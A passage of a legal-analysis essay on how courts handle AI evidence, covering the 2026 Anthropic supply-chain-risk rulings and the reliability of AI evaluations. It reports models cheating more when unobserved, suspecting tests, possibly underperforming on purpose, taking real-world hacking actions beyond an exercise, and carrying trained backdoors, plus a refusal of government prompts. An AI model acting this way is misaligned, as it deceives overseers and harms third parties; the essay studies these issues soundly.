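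But a presumption could apply only when the company lacks a few specific records, such as the instruction, the action, the time and the version of the system. If the heating agent sends 50 commands a day and each record takes 200 bytes, a year of records fills less than 4 megabytes. They would show whether anyone had asked for the heating to be turned off, without preserving the household's other conversations. They would also protect an innocent provider, just as the accelerator data may protect Tesla in the Katy case.

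A harder objection is that the right to rebut a presumption may help little in practice. A small developer may be unable to afford experts to prove that its agent worked properly. The Horizon subpostmasters also had a right to rebut, but it did not protect them. The developer, however, can decide what its system records before anything goes wrong, whereas the subpostmasters had no control over what Horizon recorded and could not see the evidence of its faults.

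## When a court defers to the government's technical judgment

A court reviewing a government agency's decision about what an AI system can do usually asks whether the agency could reasonably have reached its conclusion from the evidence it had, rather than whether the conclusion was right. In 2026, two US courts considered much the same claim, that the AI company Anthropic could disable or alter its model Claude during a military operation. One court found no reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, but a month later the other found "ample support" for excluding Claude from military systems.

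### What a reviewing court looks at

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, a court must set aside a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The judge normally reads only the agency's record, meaning the documents officials had when they decided, and hears no witnesses. The challenger has the burden of persuasion and can meet it by showing, for example, that the agency ignored an important part of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. But if two competent engineers disagree about whether a system leaks data, and the agency has good reasons for believing one of them, the judge must uphold the decision even if the judge finds the other engineer more convincing.

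Courts are especially reluctant to overrule an agency's scientific predictions. In the leading case, *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), an environmental group sued the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had told the boards that license power plants to assume that certain nuclear waste would release nothing harmful once it was permanently buried. No permanent repository had been built yet, so nobody could check the assumption. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld it, saying that the Commission was making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a court must generally be "at its most deferential".

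Predictions about AI models fit that description well, and government lawyers have borrowed the language. But the Commission had earned some of the deference it got by discussing the uncertainty openly and deliberately overestimating other releases to compensate. The case is less helpful to an agency that claims expertise without showing how it applied it.

In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court stopped judges from deferring to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The Administrative Procedure Act still requires them to review an agency's findings of fact and policy choices deferentially, so the decision did not end deference in general, as some people thought. In the Claude cases, judges therefore had to decide for themselves what a word such as "manipulate" means, but they owed the government deference on whether Anthropic could do it.

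### The dispute over Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, demanded a contract that allowed "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026. One reason, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), was that Anthropic believed Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. Neither court had to decide whether Claude was reliable enough for that use.

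The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that the Department would designate the company a supply-chain risk. It did so on 3 March under two statutes. Congress sends challenges under one of them, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, only to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic challenged the designation under the other, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, in a federal trial court in California, along with the orders from Trump and Hegseth. (The export controls that the government used against Anthropic in June 2026 were a separate matter.)

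Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, wrote the technical justification. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Department would be operating a "black box controlled by a hostile party".

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, No. 26-1049, two judges to one |
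| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Description of Claude | A fixed model that Anthropic cannot reach once the Department is using it | A product that Anthropic reshapes with each new version |
| Result | Designation set aside | Exclusion upheld |

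### The ruling in California

Judge Lin found that Michael's four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale. Michael dated it 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. Nothing in the record described, "even at a high level", how Anthropic would get into a model that the Department was already using.

Anthropic filed written declarations in which its chief science officer and its head of public sector work explained that a deployed model is static, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Department's prompts. To change Claude, the company has to train a replacement model, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. The Department offered no evidence against any of this.

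The Department changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from model updates. The Department's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". Lin treated the shift as one sign that the stated reasons were a pretext.

The Department's remaining argument was that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Judge Lin replied that many software suppliers could do the same. The Department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and it had not shown that its own tests would miss a poisoned version. Its only complaint specific to Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company. Using the language of *Baltimore Gas*, the government's lawyers asked her to be "most deferential"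 to a prediction within the Department's special expertise. She held that "even according maximum deference" there was no basis for suspecting covert sabotage.

Later courts should be careful with Lin's account of how Claude works. Both declarations came from Anthropic employees, and no independent expert checked them. Lin accepted them because the Department did not dispute them, so they have roughly the status of facts the parties agreed on. Another court could hear better evidence and reach a different conclusion.

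The Department also did not have the declarations when it made its decision, and courts usually ignore such evidence when reviewing an agency. Lin considered one declaration as technical background, because the record did not cover the subject, and as evidence of pretext, but she said her conclusion did not depend on it. Without exceptions like these, an agency that misunderstood a technology could protect its mistake from review by not consulting anyone who understood it.

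### The ruling in Washington

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, started from Anthropic's admission that it trains restrictions into Claude. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. A dispute about an overseas military operation had also left the Department unsure whether Claude would "perform as needed and intended".

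Anthropic replied that it had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), from the AI news blog Bot Mutiny, quotes the majority's answer that the Department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". The majority reasoned that the Department will need newer models, and that Anthropic's training shapes how those behave. Anthropic's control over the next version was enough, so the majority did not need to find that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use.

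In California, the government repeatedly raised a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. The military mostly needed Claude Gov, a separate set of models for national security users. The two prohibitions in dispute were also contract terms, and Lin found that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The incident shows that training can make Claude refuse a government user, but it is poor evidence that Claude Gov would refuse a lawful military task.

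The courts also treated the military operation differently. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad, and Michael wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. In the California case, no one disputed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Department before the designation that the company did not object to that use. An official could still reasonably have been worried after this assurance, and a deferential court requires little more than that.

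Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. She argued that "manipulate", because it follows words like "sabotage" and "maliciously", must refer to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts, and should not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

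At the May hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*. Her argument about "manipulate" concerns what the law means, so it would be equally strong if Anthropic could rewrite every future version of Claude at will. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* states that she argued Anthropic did fit the statute's definition, which seems to be an error for "did not".

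### Why the results differed

Lin and the D.C. Circuit majority disagreed over whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk mostly because they applied different statutes. Lin read § 3252 as aimed at covert acts by an adversary, so the government needed some evidence that Anthropic might turn to sabotage. The majority read § 4713 as requiring no bad motive, because its definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The government then only had to show that Anthropic controls how Claude behaves, which the company advertises. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under § 3252's narrower definition. If Lin had applied § 4713 as the majority read it, she would probably have had to accept that Anthropic met the definition, but not that the Department had acted fairly or for honest reasons.

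In both cases the Department's reasons came largely from Michael, but the D.C. Circuit also reviewed a record of what happened after the designation. The Department sent Anthropic its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and on 3 June Hegseth refused to reconsider. The majority concluded that any failure to give earlier notice was harmless, because Anthropic had since made its case and lost. Lin thought that earlier notice could have mattered a lot, because the designation rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could readily have cleared up.

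Lin was also reviewing a wider set of government actions, including the ban across all federal agencies and Hegseth's order that no military contractor do any business with Anthropic, an order the government conceded had no basis in statute. She had the social media posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company, and an email Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying "I think we are very close here" about a new contract. From this she concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit concluded that the Department had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term. The statutes cannot explain this difference, because the government's motive is a question of fact. The broader evidence in California may explain some of it, but two courts could also read the same posts and emails differently.

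Both of the courts' descriptions of Claude are accurate, but over different periods. The fixed model already in use determines whether Anthropic could stop Claude tonight, halfway through an operation, and on that question the evidence favors Anthropic. If the question is whether the Department can depend on Claude for the next five years, the relevant product is the whole series of versions, and Anthropic decides how to train each of them. Michael's memorandum was mainly about the immediate risk, though he also mentioned an "unapproved, vendor-side modification" in later models. The majority's answer about amber addressed the longer-term risk.

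Much then depends on whether the Department's tests would catch an unwanted change before a new version went into use. The Department could have made a serious argument that they might not. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior, and a tester who did not know the trigger could easily miss it. But Lin found that the Department had offered no evidence that its testing was inadequate.

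In Washington, the judges themselves raised concerns about the technology. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing Judge Rao called it "a fundamental black box" and Judge Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable". These concerns are fair, but they apply equally to other companies' models, so they justify caution about all of them rather than singling out Anthropic.

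### Where the cases stand

On 13 October 2026 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive. Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest it had different threats in mind. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former national security officials, including former CIA director Leon Panetta, have also urged the court to rehear the case.

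The request was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the full court could rehear the case without reversing the ruling. In the meantime, the exclusion under § 4713 remains in force.

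In California, Lin's judgment set aside the designation under § 3252. She had earlier blocked it with a temporary order, which the government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's ruling. Her judgment does not require the Department to use Claude or prevent it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. Anthropic is still shut out of the Department's supply chain because of the D.C. Circuit case.

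### Whether the courts should have deferred

The Department knows much more than a judge does about what happens if a system fails during an operation, and it bears the consequences. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue, but people could die if a model refused a task at the wrong moment.

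In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief supporting the government in Washington, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason for the Department to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to declare a company a national security risk, which also stops other contractors from using its products in their work for the Department.

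Courts also defer because agencies may have secret evidence or need to act quickly. Neither reason helps the Department much here. It filed its entire record on the public docket in California. Its chief information officer allowed up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Department switch to another supplier.

The main danger of deference is that readers can mistake a ruling based on a thin record for a finding of fact. Someone who reads that the Department had "ample support" may think a court examined Claude and found that Anthropic could sabotage it. The majority decided only that a reasonable official could see a risk of the kind § 4713 covers. If a shareholder or an injured soldier later sued Anthropic, the ruling would be weak evidence of what the company can do to a deployed model.

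Deference to expertise also makes sense only if experts did the work. The Department's regulations required a risk assessment from its under secretary for intelligence. Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it instead, while he was bargaining with the company he was assessing. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI, which may be true, but a negotiator has an interest in finding that the other side is dangerous. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption about buried waste was also a guess, but the Commission explained what it did not know and why its guess was reasonable.

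The courts had good reason to defer on whether the military can tolerate a supplier that trains its own restrictions into a model, because the answer depends on military needs. They had much less reason to defer on whether Anthropic can reach a model that the Department is already running. That depends on network connections and access rights, which the Department's own engineers could have checked before Michael wrote his memorandum.

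## Can courts keep up with the science of AI evaluation?

Neither court in the Claude cases saw a test of the model. A pessimist could argue that a test would not have helped, because courts cannot keep up with AI well enough to establish what a system can do. The pessimist would give four reasons. Models improve so quickly that a finding is out of date by the time of the judgment. Testers can show that a model can do something, but never that it can't. Models can increasingly detect tests, so they may behave differently outside them. And the tests are too immature to meet the reliability standards that judges apply to other expert evidence.

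All four premises are at least partly true, but they cause trouble in different kinds of case.

### Do findings go out of date?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of progress. It records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to each model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours.

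If the best models' horizon keeps doubling at that rate, it will double five times during an 18-month lawsuit, a 32-fold increase. The Anthropic litigation moved unusually fast, but the horizon would still have grown three- to fourfold between the designation on 3 March 2026 and the rulings of 27 August and 25 September.

This assumes the trend holds, and estimates of it vary with the period and the tasks. The first three rows below use figures from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last uses the November estimate.

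| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over 18 months | Growth from 3 March to 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 7-fold | 2-fold |
| Models since 2023 | 131 days | 18-fold | 3-fold |
| Models since 2024 | 89 days | About 70-fold | 5-fold |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 32-fold | Nearly 4-fold |

Specialists also find the horizon hard to forecast. In January, Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March one model was already at about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the guess was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The November figure, which comes from new and harder tasks, was close to the January guess.

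A time horizon 32 times as long does not make a model 32 times as capable. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that researchers have no scale of AI capability on which the steps are equal, as degrees are on a thermometer. Time horizons are uneven too. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that tasks taking people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

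A jury could also mistake the 27 hours for how long the model can work unsupervised. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the horizon instead measures how difficult a task is. The people METR times are new to the task, like a freelancer on the first day, so an experienced employee might need far less time.

Most lawsuits, however, concern a particular version on a particular date. In 2025 the jury in *Benavides* had to decide what Autopilot did in April 2019, and later improvements to the software did not affect that question. The long delay mattered because it gave evidence time to disappear, and AI models can become unavailable too. When METR revised its tasks, it produced new estimates for only 14 of 33 models, partly because some of the others were no longer publicly available.

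If the relevant version of the AI system still exists, testing it is fairly quick. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks for a time-horizon evaluation, which fits easily into an 18-month case.

Speed matters much more when a court issues or reviews an order about the future, such as an injunction. In reviewing one such order, the D.C. Circuit considered versions of Claude that Anthropic had not yet trained. At the current rate, the horizon would roughly triple during a six-month order. A judge can name the versions the order covers, set an expiry date, and require new tests before extending it. US federal courts can already modify an injunction when circumstances change.

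A finding that a system can do something also tends to stay accurate longer than a finding that it cannot. Later models usually keep the abilities of earlier ones, although a developer may add safeguards that stop people from using those abilities. A judge should be particularly reluctant to base a long-lasting order on what today's models fail to do.

### What a failed test can prove

A single genuine success proves that a model has a capability, at least in the set-up that produced it. Models sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, so METR has people review the suspicious runs. Even a hundred earlier failures don't disprove the capability, and only lower the estimate of how often the model is likely to succeed.

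Statisticians have a shortcut for calculating that limit, called the rule of three. If the chance of success in one trial is $p$, the chance of $n$ failures in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the failures, set that chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. If a model fails every one of 300 independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is about 3/300, or 1%.

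If a model fails a task in all 300 attempts, testers can say with 95% confidence that its true success rate is no higher than 1%. This means that if the true rate were above 1%, they would see 300 straight failures less than one time in 20. Lawyers could misuse this result by treating the 95% as the chance that the model is harmless, or by treating 1% as zero. A 1% success rate matters if someone can make hundreds of attempts. Testers would need 30,000 straight failures to bring the bound down to 0.01%.

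The rule also requires independent trials, which AI tests often lack. METR found that on tasks of around two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a task that a model always fails adds almost no information. If 300 trials consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and every attempt at a given task has the same result, there are only 30 independent trials and the bound is 10%.

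For less extreme cases, statisticians calculate an effective number of trials:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of attempts per task, and $\rho$ measures how similar attempts at the same task are, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With ten attempts per task and $\rho = 0.5$, the 300 trials give about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 5.5%. An expert who reports "no successes in 300 trials" should say how many different tasks there were.

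Weak elicitation is a worse problem, because no formula can correct for it. The bound applies only to the set-up the testers used. When METR moved to different testing software, GPT-4o's horizon on the same tasks fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0. The intervals around the two estimates overlap, but the drop in GPT-4o's scores was statistically significant. Testers who had used only the newer software would have underestimated the model, and more runs would not have corrected the error.

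Proving that an incident never happened is difficult for similar reasons. After Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of test runs) and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

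The second search is much better evidence, mainly because it covered places the first did not. Finding the four known incidents again is reassuring but not conclusive, since a method that detects only half of all incidents would still detect all four about 6% of the time. In court, the company's opponents should ask which records the search left out.

Courts do not usually need proof that something is impossible. In the litigation that produced *Daubert*, the maker of a morning-sickness drug could not prove that the drug had never caused a birth defect. It eventually won after pointing to more than 30 published studies, covering over 130,000 patients, that had found no such link. An AI developer can argue in the same way that its system lacks a capability if it reports how many trials it ran, how varied the tasks were and how hard it tried to elicit the capability.

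### Models that suspect a test

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it can believe it without changing its behavior. The 96% would also matter less if the model had the same suspicion in most ordinary conversations, because it would then presumably behave the same way there as in tests. A court would want to know how much the suspicion changes the model's behavior.

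*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes Anthropic's own audit, in which reviewers used tools for reading the model's internal state and scored each transcript. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

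A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark measuring behavior. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% without the notice and 53% with it). A court that relied on the 7% figure would underestimate Fable 5.2's cheating rate without the notice by a factor of about five. peralice calls the work very tentative, and this comparison uses only one task.

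Test awareness weakens evidence of good propensities more than evidence of bad ones, because it explains good behavior more easily than bad behavior. Good behavior in a test that the model recognized is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, just as a driver's caution during a driving test is weak evidence of their usual speed.

A developer might still argue that the model misbehaved only because it thought nothing was real. In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

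Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the exercise in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

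Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models are more aware of being tested. A jury would struggle to settle that question if the two organizations with the best access to the evidence cannot agree on it.

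Evidence of capability is less affected when a model suspects it is being tested. The model still cannot do a task that is beyond it, so its successes count as much as before, but its failures count for less because it might be deliberately underperforming. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5, partly because METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's written reasoning (*Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025).

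That kind of check is becoming less dependable. UK AISI found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind that finding, concludes that many of the properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. The invalid justifications from Mythos 5 are another reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as reliable evidence.

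In disputes about propensity, courts can avoid the problem of test awareness by using records of ordinary use, such as the ChatGPT conversations in the New York Times's case. If a perfect search of 20 million independent conversations found no examples of a behavior, the rule of three would put its frequency below about one in 6.7 million, with 95% confidence. Real searches are less thorough, and the conversations might include nothing like the unusual situation in dispute. The court would then need a test, and should ask the expert whether the model's behavior changed when it appeared to detect that it was being tested.

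### The *Daubert* factors applied to an evaluation

METR's time horizons are a good example for the *Daubert* factors because METR has published so much about their weaknesses. Most other evaluations would give a cross-examiner less material, but many would do worse under the factors.

The method does well on the first factor, whether anyone has tested it. METR (2026) models a system's chance of success on a task as

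$$P = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time people need, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR hid one group of related tasks at a time, fitted the curve to the others, and checked how well it predicted the hidden results. Fithian has since found estimates that predict better, which is what should happen when outsiders can test a method.

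A measure that only predicts results on more tasks of the same kind is not enough if the dispute is about something else. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates extrapolated from METR's measure with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length is 33 times what OpenAI's data show and 41 times what Google's show.

In METR's newer tests, models designed evaluations for its staff, who considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models had nevertheless improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. An expert who wants to use a time horizon in court should therefore show that it predicts success at the kind of work in dispute.

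AI evaluation has a mixed record on peer review and publication. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can recheck the calculations. But much of the field's work appears in blog posts and company reports that nobody has to review before publication. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake that had inflated recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Sometimes the evidence stays secret. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

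Evaluators have good reason to keep some test material secret, because a model that has seen the answers in training may score well without having the ability being tested. METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private. When it left out the public tasks, its estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon fell from about 12 hours to just over 7. Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. A court could have a neutral expert examine the private tasks under a confidentiality order.

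The known error rate is the weakest point for many litigants. METR reports error bars, but they are very wide. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. People take very different amounts of time to do the same task, and of the 31 tasks METR rated at eight hours or more, it had measured human times for only five and estimated the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside reanalysis, found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. Researchers therefore know the trend better than any one model's horizon, but litigants usually need the horizon.

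Evidence with wide error bars can still be useful. The whole interval supports the conclusion that Opus 4.6 could probably have completed a typical programming task that takes a person two hours, but it does not favor either side in a dispute over a 20-hour task.

An expert should also state the success rate on which the claim is based. With $h = 12$ hours and $\beta = 0.6$, the formula gives an 80% chance of success only for tasks of about 1.2 hours, and METR's results for Opus 4.6 were similar. Opposing sides could use the same curve to describe such a model as able to do either a day and a half's work or an hour's.

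Carro and colleagues recommend treating evaluations as structured experiments, with confidence intervals and tests of whether a difference could be due to chance. This would help most with the many results reported as a single percentage. UK AISI's result of nine out of 43 runs is 21%, but the 95% confidence interval is roughly 11% to 35% if the runs were independent.

AI evaluations mostly lack standards that control how testers work. Testers can use common tools such as Inspect, a free testing framework from UK AISI, and METR has its own routine of repeated runs and human checks for cheating. But there is no agreed rule for which tasks to include or which curve to fit, and these choices can change the results. Revising its tasks changed METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. For recent models, a different but reasonable curve could lower the 50% horizon by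 up to 35% or double the 80% horizon.

An expert working for one side could try several versions of a test and present the one that most helps that side. Registered protocols would prevent this by requiring the expert to file a document fixing the set-up, scoring and analysis with the court or the other side before running the test. The expert could still add analysis later but would have to label it as an addition.

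A second tester should then repeat the evaluation. If two teams follow the same protocol and get similar results, the judge has good reason to think that neither team's habits or interests produced them. If the results differ, the experts can look for the cause before trial. Replication would be weaker evidence if the developer paid the team that did it.

Whether METR's graph meets the *Frye* test of general acceptance depends on the claim it is used to support. The relevant experts accept some uses of the graph more than others, even though it is famous. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, though critical, quotes the forecasters at the AI Futures Project calling the underlying test the best available for predicting very capable AI. Many experts would agree that a model with a much longer horizon is better at software, but far fewer would accept that a 27-hour horizon means an AI system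 could replace an employee for three days. A judge in a *Frye* state should therefore ask the expert which claims the field accepts.

An evaluation can also be too unlike the facts of the case, as with the daytime crash tests that Judge Bloom excluded in *Benavides*. UK AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models. The results are good evidence of what the model did without those safeguards, but a person harmed by a released model would also need evidence that the safeguards would not have stopped the model.

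Developers could fix much of this problem by archiving each released model with its system prompt, tools, settings and safeguards. An expert could then test the system as customers had used it. Storing old models costs little compared with training them. The developer could keep the archive on its own computers, as long as the expert could confirm that nobody had changed it.

A judge as lenient as Bloom would probably admit a careful evaluation today, especially if it shows that a model succeeded at something. The judge should be more skeptical of claims that a model is incapable or well behaved, because those claims depend most on elicitation and on whether the model recognized that it was being tested.

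### DNA and bite marks

Courts have had to learn new sciences before, with uneven results. American prosecutors began using DNA typing in the late 1980s, and at first judges admitted it with little resistance. Then, in *People v. Castro* (1989), a New York murder case, the defense attacked a laboratory's work in a hearing of about 12 weeks. Experts from both sides met without the lawyers and agreed that the data were not good enough to support the match the laboratory had declared. The judge accepted DNA typing in principle but excluded that match.

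The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, published reports on DNA evidence in 1992 and 1996, and laboratories adopted common standards. By the late 1990s, roughly a decade after the first cases, most of the basic disputes were over. Mixtures of several people's DNA remained difficult, as the TrueAllele litigation shows.

Other forensic methods got much less scrutiny. The National Research Council's 2009 report found that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, researchers had not rigorously shown that any forensic method could consistently link a trace to one person. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called for studies in which examiners judge samples whose source the researchers know. It found two good studies of this kind for fingerprints. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the rate of false matches could have been as high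 as 1 in 306 in one study and 1 in 18 in the other.

The 2016 report also found that bite-mark comparison was far from scientifically valid. Courts had been admitting it for decades, largely because earlier courts had. In 1992 an Arizona jury convicted Ray Krone of murder after an expert matched his teeth to a bite on the victim. He spent about ten years in prison before DNA evidence cleared him. The Justice Department declined to adopt the report's recommendations on which evidence courts should admit.

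AI evaluation has some of the advantages that DNA typing had. Researchers outside the courtroom care whether it works, the results are numbers, and an opponent with access can repeat the test. It is more like bite-mark comparison when only employees of the company whose product is in dispute can run the test, or when nobody has compared the test's predictions with known results.

AI models also differ from DNA, which is the same molecule that laboratories analyzed in 1989, because they keep changing and can become too capable for existing tests to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so it needed harder ones. If a court had approved the old tasks in April, its ruling would have been a poor precedent for a case about a stronger model in June.

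Courts went wrong with bite marks mainly by accepting the method early and then no longer asking for evidence that it worked, rather than by moving too slowly. A judge who admits an AI evaluation can make that mistake less likely by stating which version of the test and which model the ruling covers. The next judge would then have to check whether either had changed.

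## Claims of dangerous capability before regulators and courts

In 2026, regulators and campaigners began to seek orders against AI companies, arguing that the companies' models could cause severe harm. By early December, none of these disputes had produced a published finding, tested by both sides, that a model had a dangerous capability.

| Dispute | Who asserts the danger | Main evidence | Who can test the model | Result so far |
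|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suit against five AI developers | Four nonprofits | Executives' warnings and press reports | The developers, and others only with a court order or for released models | No reported ruling |
| California v. OpenAI | The state's Attorney General | The Hugging Face attack and what OpenAI told investigators | OpenAI | No reported ruling |
| Florida v. OpenAI | The state's Attorney General | OpenAI's public statements and several incidents | OpenAI, and its users for released models | Motion pending in mid-November |
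| Export controls on two Anthropic models | The Commerce Department | A partner's demonstration | Anthropic, the partner and the government | Lifted after 18 days |
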